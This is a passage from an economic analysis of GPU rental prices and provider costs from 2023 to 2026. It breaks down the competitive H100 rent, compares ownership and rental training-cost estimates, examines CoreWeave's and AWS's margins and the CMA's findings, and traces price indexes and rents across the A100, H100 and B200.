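In the earlier example, the competitive rent was $2.77 an hour for a chip with an installed cost of $40,000. To split that cost, we again assume that an H100 server costs about 1.4 times as much as its GPUs. We also use Cottier and colleagues' assumption that the network between servers makes up 19 percent of a cluster's hardware cost. The chip then accounts for about $23,100 of the $40,000, the rest of the server for $9,300 and the network for $7,600.

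| Part of the rent | Dollars per hour sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's loss of value | $0.85 | 30% |
| Loss of value of the rest of the server | $0.34 | 12% |
| Loss of value of the network | $0.28 | 10% |
| Return on the money tied up, at 10% a year | $0.46 | 16% |
| Energy | $0.10 | 4% |
| Buildings, operations staff and repairs | $0.20 | 7% |
| Unsold hours, at 80% occupancy | $0.55 | 20% |
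| Profit beyond a normal return | $0.00 | 0% |

The chip's price affects more than the first line, because the provider also needs a return on the money spent on the chip and has to cover its cost for unsold hours. Including those, the chip accounts for half of the rent, so if NVIDIA halved the chip's price and nothing else changed, the competitive rent would fall by 25 percent. A forecaster who uses the bare chip's price as a stand-in for rent would expect a fall of 50 percent.

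The least certain cost is the $0.20 assumed for buildings, staff and repairs. CoreWeave's accounts, discussed below, suggest it is too low.

### Training runs priced both ways

Cottier and colleagues collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip from 2015 to 2023, including 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices. They used these to estimate the cost of the final training run for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released.

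For owned hardware, the estimate has three steps:

installed cost per chip = chip price × server factor × 1.23

value at the start of training = installed cost / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

hardware cost of training = value at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760

The server factor covers the processors, memory and other parts around the chip. It was 1.54 for NVIDIA's P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. Cottier and colleagues used the average, 1.64, for most other chips. The factor of 1.23 adds the network. The second and third steps apply the depreciation rate described earlier, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year.

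An A100 that cost $15,000 in 2020 would have an installed cost of about $30,600 and lose $1.12 of value per hour when new. After 18 months the hourly loss would be $0.69.

Providers also pay for energy. Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs draw 75 percent of their maximum power on average and TPUs 43 percent. They added 10 percent for cooling and power distribution at hyperscalers and 25 percent elsewhere.

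On average, chips made up 44 percent of the cost of hardware and energy, other server parts 29 percent, the network 17 percent and energy 9 percent. The split between chips and other server parts comes from the three NVIDIA comparisons, and the network's share of hardware cost is a constant, so these averages can't show whether chips' share of the cost has grown.

The rental estimate is simpler, since it is the price per chip-hour multiplied by the number of chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues looked for the same chip's price at the developer's most likely provider, such as Google Cloud for Google's models, at the nearest date. They used three-year commitment prices by default. Quotes they requested from cloud companies could be well below list prices, and they judged the three-year price closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter contract.

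| Method | Models | Growth in cost a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 times |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 times |
| Owned hardware and energy, without TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 times |

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against actual costs for only two models. BLOOM, an open language model, took 1.16 million A100-hours. Their ownership method gives a cost of $0.8 million, or $0.69 per chip-hour, and their rental method gives $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour. They put the true cost at about $1.2 million, or $1.03 per chip-hour, based on the project's budget and the final run's share of its energy use. For OPT-175B, a model from Meta, they estimated $0.7 million to own and $1.5 million to rent, while Meta's training log implies $1.98 million. The ownership method was too low for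 both models, while the rental method was too high for BLOOM and too low for OPT-175B.

### How much of the factor of two is profit

The ownership method leaves out buildings, operations staff, maintenance, interest and unsold hours. A provider has to cover these costs, so the rent it charges would exceed the estimate even if it made no excess profit.

For the chip in the $2.77 example, the ownership method would count $1.46 of lost value and $0.10 of energy, or $1.56 an hour. The competitive rent of $2.77 is 1.8 times as high, even though the provider's markup is 1. Cottier and colleagues used three-year commitments, under which the customer pays for every hour, so it may be fairer to leave out unsold hours. The rent is then $2.22, or 1.4 times the ownership estimate. If these proportions also held for the chips in the study, omitted costs would explain a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, leaving a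 markup of roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

The average ratio of two between rent and ownership cost depends partly on how old the chips were when developers trained on them. Cottier and colleagues assume that the hourly cost of owned hardware falls by 28 percent a year, which makes it 48 percent lower for a two-year-old chip than for a new one. But they note that the rental prices in their data were sparse and stable over time. If a chip's rent hasn't changed over those two years, its ratio of rent to ownership cost has nearly doubled.

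TPUs had no sale price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost by taking the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. This gave about $5,000 for each of four generations. The estimated hardware cost includes only part of Google's profit as the chip's designer.

### What the similar growth rates can show

Cottier and colleagues tested whether the costs of owning and renting grew at different rates. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least as large as the one they found would occur 13 percent of the time (p = 0.13). They concluded that cloud prices are a valid way to estimate growth in training costs.

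That conclusion is reasonable for total costs but less informative about prices, because both totals multiply a price per chip-hour by the same number of chip-hours. When developers use many more chip-hours each year, both totals rise quickly, and a difference between the price trends is easy to overlook.

If chip-hours double every year, the hourly cost of owning stays flat and the hourly rent rises by 5 percent a year, then the total cost of owning doubles each year and the total cost of renting grows by a factor of 2.1. After eight years, this small difference raises the ratio of rent to ownership cost by nearly half.

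The ratio of 2.5 to 2.4 implies that rent per chip-hour rose about 4 percent a year faster than the cost of owning, or about a third over seven years. The p-value and the rounded growth rates imply a 90 percent interval of roughly 0 to 10 percent a year for this difference. At the top of that range, rent would have almost doubled relative to the cost of owning in seven years. The study is good evidence against a very fast rise in the price of renting relative to owning, but it doesn't establish that the two moved together.

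A rise of 4 percent a year would still be small compared with hardware progress. If FLOP per dollar of hardware grew by 33 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2022, FLOP per dollar of rent would grow by about 28 percent a year.

The result also depends on the TPU estimates. Without TPUs, the cost of owning grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, significantly faster than with them. The rental figure of 2.5 includes TPUs, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of whether renting became much cheaper relative to owning. Cottier and colleagues don't give a rental growth rate for the 22 models alone.

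The depreciation rate matters less. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year cut the ownership estimates by 15 percent on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10 percent. Neither change significantly affected the growth rate. The larger limitation for a forecaster in 2026 is that the price data end in 2023, before Blackwell chips went on sale.

### The engineers in the rent and the engineers in the laboratory

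Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Gemini Ultra, including experiments. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of it, hardware for 47 to 64 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent. The staff figure covers the researchers, engineers and managers who develop the model. The laboratory pays them whether it rents or owns its chips, so the figure is not the share of engineering in a cloud bill.

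The study excludes the cost of the staff who install servers, replace failed parts and keep the data centre's network working. A renter pays for this work through the rent, while an owner has to hire staff or pay another company to do it. The cluster that trained BLOOM had one to two hardware failures a week among 384 GPUs. NVIDIA's warranty may cover the replacement chip, but someone still has to find the fault and restart the job.

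The cost per chip-hour depends heavily on the number of chips. Suppose an owner needs five operations engineers at $330,000 a year each, the median that Cottier and colleagues used for development staff. Their salaries would add $1.88 to each chip-hour if the owner ran 100 chips around the clock, but only 2 cents with 10,000 chips, if five people could manage them. Renting can therefore be cheaper for a small laboratory, even at a substantial markup, because the laboratory shares the provider's staff with other customers.

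### What it costs CoreWeave to rent out chips

The accounts of a neocloud such as CoreWeave resemble a cost breakdown for a GPU cluster more closely than those of a company like Amazon do. The table uses the income statement in CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

| Cents per dollar of revenue | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation and amortisation | 46 | 54 |
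| Sales, marketing and administration | 17 | 9 |
| Other operating costs, such as power, data-centre leases and operations staff | 35 | 39 |
| Operating profit or loss | 2 | −2 |
| Net interest | 22 | 25 |

CoreWeave doesn't report electricity costs separately in these results, but its power capacity sets a rough upper limit on them. Its active capacity grew by nearly 500 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts during the second quarter of 2026, so it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts. If the company used all of that around the clock and paid $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have cost about $220 million, or 8 percent of revenue. Even if electricity prices doubled, passing on the increase would raise rents by at most about 8 percent.

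Most of the 39 cents in other operating costs must therefore have gone on things other than power. This casts doubt on the competitive example's allowance of $0.30 an hour for energy and operations. If a company spreads the $40,000 installed cost evenly over six years, depreciation is $0.76 per chip-hour. CoreWeave spent 71 cents on other operating costs for each dollar of depreciation. At that ratio, energy, buildings and operations would cost $0.54 per chip-hour, and the competitive rent would be $3.07 instead of $2.77. This may overstate the running cost of an established cluster, since a fast-growing company pays for buildings and staff before all its chips are bringing in revenue.

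Interest is a much larger cost than electricity. CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt at the end of June 2026, up from $21 billion six months earlier. Its net interest for the half-year was equivalent to an annual rate of about 8 percent on the average of those two balances. New borrowing can cost much more. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that yields on some of its bonds had recently passed 16 percent. Using 16 percent as the cost of capital in the original example would raise the rent from $2.77 to $3.11.

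Customers provide some of the financing by paying in advance, which in effect lends the provider money. CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). If a customer could have earned 10 percent a year on the money it prepaid, an hour paid for a year in advance at $2 effectively costs $2.20. Hourly rates from contracts with large prepayments therefore understate the price of renting.

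CoreWeave's margin depends greatly on which costs are subtracted. In the second quarter of 2026, its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) were 59 percent of revenue. That figure excludes the cost of the chips and pay in shares. The operating margin, which includes both, was −2 percent. After interest and tax, the company lost 24 cents per dollar of revenue.

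CoreWeave's operating margin also fell, from 20 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 4 percent a year later (CoreWeave 2025). It was about 6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when operating income of $207 million covered a quarter of the $846 million in net interest. Revenue that quarter covered 85 percent of operating costs and interest combined, up from 79 percent in the previous quarter.

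CoreWeave's markup is below 1 based on its accounts alone. Rapid growth makes the markup look lower than it would at a company of constant size, because some of the debt pays for equipment that isn't yet installed. The value of CoreWeave's property and equipment rose by 53 percent in the first half of 2026. Investors can accept losses now if they expect those chips to earn money later, so the losses don't prove that CoreWeave's rents are too low to cover a chip's lifetime cost.

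### AWS and the cost of capital

The CMA's *Appendix E*, part of its cloud investigation, compares AWS's and Microsoft's return on capital employed (operating profit divided by the money invested in the business) with their cost of capital. In a competitive market, the return should about equal the cost of capital in the long run.

The CMA estimated the cost of capital from the return that shareholders expect, since Amazon and Microsoft have little long-term debt. It started with a risk-free interest rate, added a premium for the risk of investing in large cloud companies, then adjusted for inflation and tax. The result was 10 to 14 percent a year before tax.

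AWS's return has been above this range since 2015 and over 20 percent since 2016. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, earned a return of more than 20 percent in each of the last three years studied. In its final decision, the CMA concluded that both companies had earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital" for several years.

AWS's operating margin was 37 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in the first quarter of 2025. An operating margin is not a markup, because operating costs don't include a return for the people who provide the capital. The CMA's figures make it possible to add one. If m is the operating margin, R the return on capital and k the cost of capital, the business uses m / R dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly revenue, and:

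markup = 1 / (1 − m + k × m / R)

The table applies this to AWS. The CMA removed its preferred estimate of AWS's return from the published version, so the table uses the CMA's next-best estimate, which subtracts an estimate of current liabilities from AWS's assets.

| Year | Operating margin | Return on capital | Implied markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30% | 37% | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| 2021 | 30% | 37% | 1.23 to 1.28 |
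| 2022 | 29% | 32% | 1.19 to 1.25 |
| 2023 | 27% | 28% | 1.16 to 1.21 |
| 2024 | 37% | 30% | 1.25 to 1.33 |

A markup of 1.2 or 1.3 is valuable to AWS but far too small to explain why rents can be several times the purchase price of the hardware. The markup also shows no steady trend. The margin rose by ten percentage points in 2024, but the return on capital rose by only two, because AWS needed about $1.23 of capital for each dollar of revenue, up from $0.96 a year earlier. The change in margin therefore overstates how much more profitable the business became.

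AWS and Microsoft disputed the CMA's method. AWS argued that its capital should include cash, goodwill and the value of its brand, which would lower the return. The CMA replied that cash finances a business but isn't needed to operate it, and that AWS had not shown that it spent money separately to create the other assets. AWS's capital would have to more than double for its 2024 return to fall from 30 to 14 percent. Including assets from acquisitions changed the return by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even when measured against total assets, the CMA's most cautious measure, the return was 26 percent, which implies a markup of 1.21 to 1.29.

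Microsoft argued that the analysis left out early investments in Azure that no longer appear on its balance sheet. Those investments matter to the lifetime return on building a cloud business, but they are less relevant to current prices, since a new competitor would have to pay for today's equipment rather than the equipment Microsoft used before 2018.

The CMA published its decision on 31 July 2025 and recommended considering whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose specific rules on them. According to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, the CMA later accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services instead and planned to investigate only Microsoft's productivity software.

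### How long the accounts say a server lasts

Providers' reported profits depend partly on how many years they choose to spread the cost of a server over. In January 2023 Google extended the assumed life of its servers from four years to six. For a $40,000 chip, this change would reduce depreciation from $1.14 to $0.76 an hour and raise reported profit by $0.38 an hour, with no change in rental income or spending.

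Google restated earlier results to show the effect. The restatement reduced its cloud business's operating loss from 16 to 12 percent of revenue for 2021, and from 11 to 7 percent for 2022. AWS changed its assumptions in 2020 and 2022, and Microsoft did so in 2020 and 2023. Microsoft told the CMA that these changes explained part of the rise in measured profits.

The CMA expected a longer assumed server life to have little effect on the return on capital, and its tests on AWS supported this. A longer life raises profit in the early years, but it also keeps the servers' value on the balance sheet higher, so the return is a larger profit divided by more capital. Operating margins don't account for capital, so comparing them between years with different assumptions about server life can mislead.

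Even a consistent depreciation assumption may not match a chip's real loss of value. Writing off a $40,000 chip in equal instalments over six years comes to about $6,700 a year. At the rate that Cottier and colleagues used, the chip would lose about $11,000 in the first year, $8,000 in the second and $5,800 in the third. The accounts would understate the cost in the first two years and overstate it after that. A fast-growing company has mostly young chips, so its profits would look too high. If old chips hold their value better, as rents for the A100 suggested in 2026, the error is smaller, and profits could even look too low.

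### From a company's margin to one GPU-hour

AWS's margin covers CPU machines, storage, databases and software as well as GPUs, and the CMA didn't have enough data to calculate AWS's return without AI. The CMA's estimate for Oracle, which also rents out NVIDIA chips, has the same limitation. Operating margins on Oracle's cloud services were somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, but a profitable database service could make up for low profits on GPUs.

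Gross margins are an even poorer measure of markups. Microsoft Cloud's gross margin was 71 percent in the company's 2024 financial year. This is the margin after infrastructure costs, but before research, sales, administration or any return on capital, and it also covers business software and part of LinkedIn. OVHcloud, a European provider with a narrower range of products, had an estimated gross margin of 40 percent on its public cloud in the same year.

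Changes in margins are also an unreliable guide to changes in prices. Google's cloud business went from losing 43 cents per dollar of revenue in 2020 to making 5 cents in 2023, while most of its list prices fell slightly after adjusting for inflation. Part of the improvement came from the new depreciation assumption. A growing provider can also spread the costs of research, sales and half-empty data centres over more customers, which raises its margin without any increase in rental prices.

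When customers sign long contracts, a provider's current profits don't closely track current rental prices. In August 2026, Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's prices for its newest chips were "setting new highs" and that its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. CoreWeave announced a loss of $626 million at the same time. Much of its revenue comes from contracts signed earlier, so higher rental prices affect its income only as it signs new ones. By the end of September, its backlog of contracted and expected revenue had reached $132.5 billion, equal to nine years of sales at the third quarter's rate.

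## GPU rental prices from 2023 to December 2026

Price indexes for GPU rents are more current than providers' accounts. They sometimes differ by a third, but the broad history is clear. H100 rents fell much faster than the chip's purchase price until late 2025, then rose through much of 2026. By October 2026, a dollar of rent bought almost the same amount of BF16 computation on a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, as on an H100. For buyers, Blackwell hardware provided about twice as much computation per dollar as H100s.

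### What the indexes measure

Advertised rates are the easiest prices to collect, but they are only offers, and in a shortage new customers may be unable to rent a chip at the advertised price. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, providers usually fix their on-demand price and let occupancy vary. They cut the price if too many chips are idle and raise it if every chip is in use, so an advertised price can stay flat for months and then jump.

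Completed transactions show what someone paid, but an index can include only the deals its publisher knows about. SemiAnalysis reports that most GPU rental is done under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. To track these contracts, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and publishes the range of prices from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few it arranged itself.

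Customer invoices would show what buyers paid after discounts and credits. But an invoice from this month may reflect a price agreed two years ago, so an average of invoices would lag behind changes in market prices.

The main publishers of GPU price indexes measure rental prices differently. Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, according to the companies' description in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). Silicon Data publishes daily indexes and, in the figures its chief executive quotes, treats on-demand prices at neoclouds as a separate group. CF Benchmarks automatically collects on-demand prices from providers and marketplaces for its H100 index.

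SemiAnalysis has two price series for the H100. One is the survey of one-year contracts. The other, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an hourly average of prices from clouds and marketplaces combined with survey data. The index gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. That rule keeps out errors, but it could also make the index lag when prices really do jump.

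Platts, a price-reporting business best known for oil, joined them on 1 December 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists 16 daily assessments. They price on-demand and interruptible time on four chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300), in both dollars per chip-hour and dollars per million output tokens. Pricing interruptible time separately removes one common source of confusion, because it is a worse product than on-demand time.

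Estimates of rental prices depend heavily on the method used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two H100 measures from mid-October 2026. An index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers was $3.53, or 29 percent higher. EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of either measure, but its description of the first fits Ornn's method. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, while the median counts small and large providers equally, so part of the gap may be a volume discount.

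Published B200 prices vary even more. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite was $3.68 an hour, while Ornn's index reached $4.95. In early December, published readings ranged from $6.62 to $8.92. An analyst who used the low reading one month and the high reading the next would find a 35 percent increase even if no price had changed.

Such gaps now matter to traders as well as forecasters. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the first trading day for futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. At $2.74 an hour, a contract is worth $2,000, and the $0.79 difference between the two October measures would change its value by $577.

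The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has asked for public views on these markets in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. The law firm Willkie (2026) summarises the CFTC's concerns: the market is fragmented, most prices come from opaque private deals, and an hour on one provider's chip may not be interchangeable with an hour on another's. The publishers also have commercial interests. For example, SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find GPUs to rent, and Ornn's index will determine the payouts on futures.

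### The fall from 2023 to late 2025

SemiAnalysis has the longest published price history for one chip on fixed terms. Its one-year price is generally for customers who pay 25 percent in advance. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the prepayment adds only 1 or 2 percent to the effective cost, depending on when the provider credits the money.

| Period | H100 composite | H100 on demand | H100 one-year contract, middle half of prices | Midpoint |
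|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70 to $3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65 to $3.30 | $2.98 |
| Q2 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20 to $2.50 | $2.35 |
| Q4 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85 to $3.15 | $1.90 to $2.10 | $2.00 |
| Q2 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50 to $3.00 | $1.80 to $2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.50 to $2.05 | $1.78 |
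| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00 to $2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10 to $2.70 | $2.40 |

From the first half of 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the one-year rental price fell by 44 percent, or about 21 percent a year. The composite fell by 57 percent from the second half of 2023, or about 34 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's purchase price fell by only about 7 percent a year. In 2023 the one-year rental price was about 3.5 times the chip's purchase price spread over four years of use, and by October 2025 the ratio had fallen to 2.3.

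Most of the fall in H100 rents came while the H100 was still the main chip on sale, which suggests that the end of the 2023 shortage mattered more than the arrival of Blackwell. The rent on a one-year contract fell from $2.98 in the second half of 2023 to $2.00 at the end of 2024, when Blackwell made up only a fifth of spending on AI chips. It fell another 14 percent during 2025, as Blackwell's share rose to about four-fifths. Blackwell may have had some effect before then, since customers who signed for a year in 2024 may have expected better chips and bargained for lower rents.

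The H100's rent also fell less than the theory of competing generations predicts. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance per dollar of the average chip purchase rose by a factor of about 2.3, before adjusting for inflation. If the H100's rent had fallen in line with that, a one-year contract would have cost about $1.30 an hour by late 2025, but the actual midpoint was $1.70.

AWS cut its list price by 44 percent in June 2025, long after rents elsewhere had started falling. The cut took the on-demand price in Virginia from about $12.30 to $6.88 per H100-hour. SemiAnalysis' composite was 16 percent lower in July than its second-quarter level. AWS's cut may account for some of that drop, since the composite gives hyperscalers extra weight. The one-year contract price fell by only 5 percent over the same period.

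### The rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis' headline price for one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Both figures match the midpoints of its survey ranges. The middle half of March prices ran from $2.00 to $2.70, so two customers who signed that month could easily have paid prices a third apart.

A forecaster using only the composite would have missed this rise. The composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while contract prices rose 38 percent and on-demand capacity sold out. This fits SemiAnalysis' account of the on-demand market, in which providers hold their prices steady and run out of chips.

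Even after the increase, the one-year price in April 2026 was 21 percent below its level three years earlier. But SemiAnalysis reports that providers were renewing some customers' H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years before, despite the progress in chip design since then.

Spot rents for newer chips rose much faster. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later, while the premium over the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, widened from $0.28 to $1.80. These figures imply that the H200's rent rose 55 percent, from $2.03 to $3.15, while the B200's rose 114 percent.

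Silicon Data reported smaller increases. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's chief executive said that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen by 15 to 20 percent since January for the A100, H100 and B200. The difference from Ornn's B200 figure may be due to the dates as well as the type of price. Spot prices change with each deal, whereas providers adjust on-demand prices only occasionally.

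By the autumn, rents were still rising but less steadily. EconoTimes' transaction figures imply an hourly H100 price of about $2.62 in mid-September and $2.79 on 9 October. The price was $2.74 on 16 October. The A100, a chip model more than six years old by then, also became more expensive to rent. Ornn's A100 index rose 20 percent between March and September, and an A100-hour cost about $1.56 on 23 October.

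AWS's prepaid H100 price had risen by about half since March 2025, but its on-demand price in Virginia was still $6.88 in October 2026, 2.5 times the transaction index.

The rental market showed signs of easing by late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cutting its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who thought that some start-ups had rented more than they could use. These reports come from individual sellers and brokers, and the B200 indexes had not yet fallen by early December, when even the lowest reading, $6.62, was slightly above the $6.45 of late October. SpaceX's reduced price was still higher than any of the index readings.

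### Why rents rose

Growing demand is the best-supported cause of the rise in rents. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, and that use of open models, image and video generation, and AI agents was growing. Agents use a lot of computation because they work through many steps and often run in large numbers. By March, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and half the providers it asked for 64 older chips had none available. If rents rise while every chip is busy, either customers want more hours or providers have fewer to sell. Ornn's listings show that providers had more A100 hours to sell, so demand for the A100 must have grown.

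Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rental prices to the release of new AI models. That is plausible, since a popular new model needs chips to serve it. But the timing is weak evidence, because developers were releasing models so often that almost any jump would have come soon after a release.

SemiAnalysis also argues that rents could rise much further before customers cut back, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. This may be right, but an average return isn't enough to show it. Even if some customers earn ten times their costs, a modest rent increase could drive out those who barely break even and free their chips.

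Supply could not respond quickly. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post from a company that lends against GPUs, says NVIDIA had committed its Blackwell production to hyperscalers through mid-2026. SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI laboratories were also renewing contracts on older chips, so those chips didn't return to the market.

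Resale prices suggest that working data-centre space was scarcer than old chips. At $1.56 an hour and 90 percent occupancy, an A100 earns about $12,300 a year. Subtracting running costs of $0.54 an hour leaves about $7,600, four times the $1,900 that a loose A100 cost on eBay in March 2026. If buyers could have installed these chips cheaply, the chips would have paid for themselves within months, and buyers would have bid up their price. The comparison is rough because the eBay chips may have had less memory and many need special servers, but it is consistent with power, servers and networking limiting supply.

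Memory prices probably added to the shortage without being its main cause. SemiAnalysis expected that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory would be about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, and some cloud providers delayed or abandoned new clusters. In the earlier worked example, a 15 percent increase in the installed cost of a chip raises the competitive rent by 13 percent, much less than the 38 percent rise in one-year H100 contract prices. Expensive memory can raise rents on chips that providers bought years before only indirectly, by keeping new competitors out.

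Financing affects which customers get the new chips. According to a SemiAnalysis article on GPU loans, lenders look for a customer with an investment-grade credit rating or a guarantee from a hyperscaler. This favours four- or five-year contracts with the largest AI laboratories, which often take 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity at once. By SemiAnalysis' conversion, 100 megawatts is about 48,000 of the newest Blackwell chips. A start-up that wants 64 chips for a year gets little benefit from a data centre of this kind. Cautious lending can therefore make the short-term market tighter than the market as a whole. It explains the turn in early 2026 less convincingly, because GPU lending was already new and cautious while rents were still falling.

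Prices for long contracts show whether people in the market thought the shortage would last. Ornn estimated these prices in August 2026, and those for the B300 on 1 September. If a three-year price is roughly the average of the rents for each year, comparing contracts of different lengths gives an implied rent for the later years. The table shows this implied rent as a share of the one-month price.

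| Chip | Year 1 | Average of years 2 and 3 | Average of years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 86% | 59% | 47% |
| H200 | 80% | 36% | 33% |
| B200 | 98% | 55% | 31% |
| B300 | 81% | 51% | 43% |

The B200's implied rent barely falls in the first year, then drops to about half, as one would expect if Ornn's analysts thought the shortage would last about a year. Commitment discounts probably account for part of these falls. By contrast, Silicon Data found in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand time, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of getting chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Either market sentiment changed between April and August or the two companies measure different deals.

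### Three generations on the same day

On 23 October 2026, one index listed the A100 at about $1.56 an hour, the H100 at $2.88 and the B200 at $6.45. Taking all three prices from the same index on the same day avoids most of the problems described above. The table combines these prices with NVIDIA's specifications for the versions in standard eight-chip servers.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
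| Rent per chip-hour | $1.56 | $2.88 | $6.45 |
| Peak BF16 speed without sparsity, teraFLOPS | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| BF16 FLOP per dollar of rent at peak speed | 7.2 × 10^17 | 1.24 × 10^18 | 1.26 × 10^18 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.04 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Rent per terabyte per second of bandwidth | $0.76 | $0.86 | $0.81 |

A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in BF16 but costs 2.2 times as much to rent, so moving to the newer chip saves less than 2 percent per FLOP. NVIDIA usually quotes the B200 at 4,500 teraFLOPS, which assumes sparsity. Comparing that with the H100's 989 teraFLOPS, which doesn't, would wrongly suggest a saving of about half. Blackwell chips in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks run slightly faster, at about 2,500 teraFLOPS without sparsity. If they rented for the same price as a B200, they would provide 13 percent more computation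 per dollar than an H100.

Blackwell had been much better value for renters earlier in the year. The next table compares the B200's price with an older chip's on the same index at about the same time. The older chip can be either the H100 or the H200, since both have the same peak BF16 speed, though the H200 usually rents for more because of its memory.

| Date and index | Older chip | B200 | BF16 FLOP per dollar on the B200, relative to the older chip |
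|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026, Ornn | H200, $2.03 | $2.31 | 2.0 times |
| About six weeks later, Ornn | H200, $3.15 | $4.95 | 1.4 times |
| April 2026, SemiAnalysis composite | H100, $2.82 | $3.68 | 1.7 times |
| 23 October 2026 | H100, $2.88 | $6.45 | 1.02 times |

In early March, the B200's advantage was about the same for renters as for buyers. By October, the advantage for renters had almost disappeared, mainly because the B200's rent had risen so much. If the first and last rows describe similar sales, a dollar of B200 rent bought 64 percent less computation in October than in March.

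The October result fits the theory that competing chips rent for the same price per unit of useful work. In March, the B200 was cheaper by that measure than older chips. Customers may have needed time to adapt their software to it, or providers may have priced it low to fill new clusters. Competition between renters then closed the gap by raising the B200's rent rather than lowering rents on older chips.

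The A100 doesn't fit the same rule if useful work means BF16 FLOP. It costs 72 percent more per FLOP than the H100, but nine out of ten A100s on Ornn's list were rented in September. Memory bandwidth may explain why. Generating each token requires reading the model's active weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic when a chip serves only a few users at once. Per terabyte per second of bandwidth, the rents of the three chips differ by only about 12 percent. Three chips are too few to prove that bandwidth sets the rent, and the result depends on the version of the A100, since an earlier one with 40 gigabytes of memory has about a quarter less bandwidth. Still, the similar rents per unit of bandwidth suggest that in 2026 many renters were paying to run models rather than train them.

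The B200 has 2.25 times as much memory as the H100, and its rent is higher by almost the same factor, so both offer 28 gigabytes for each dollar of hourly rent. But one B200 can hold a model that would otherwise need two or three H100s, which saves the time those chips would spend exchanging data. The A100 offers 51 gigabytes per dollar, which makes it attractive for models that take up a lot of memory but do little arithmetic per token.

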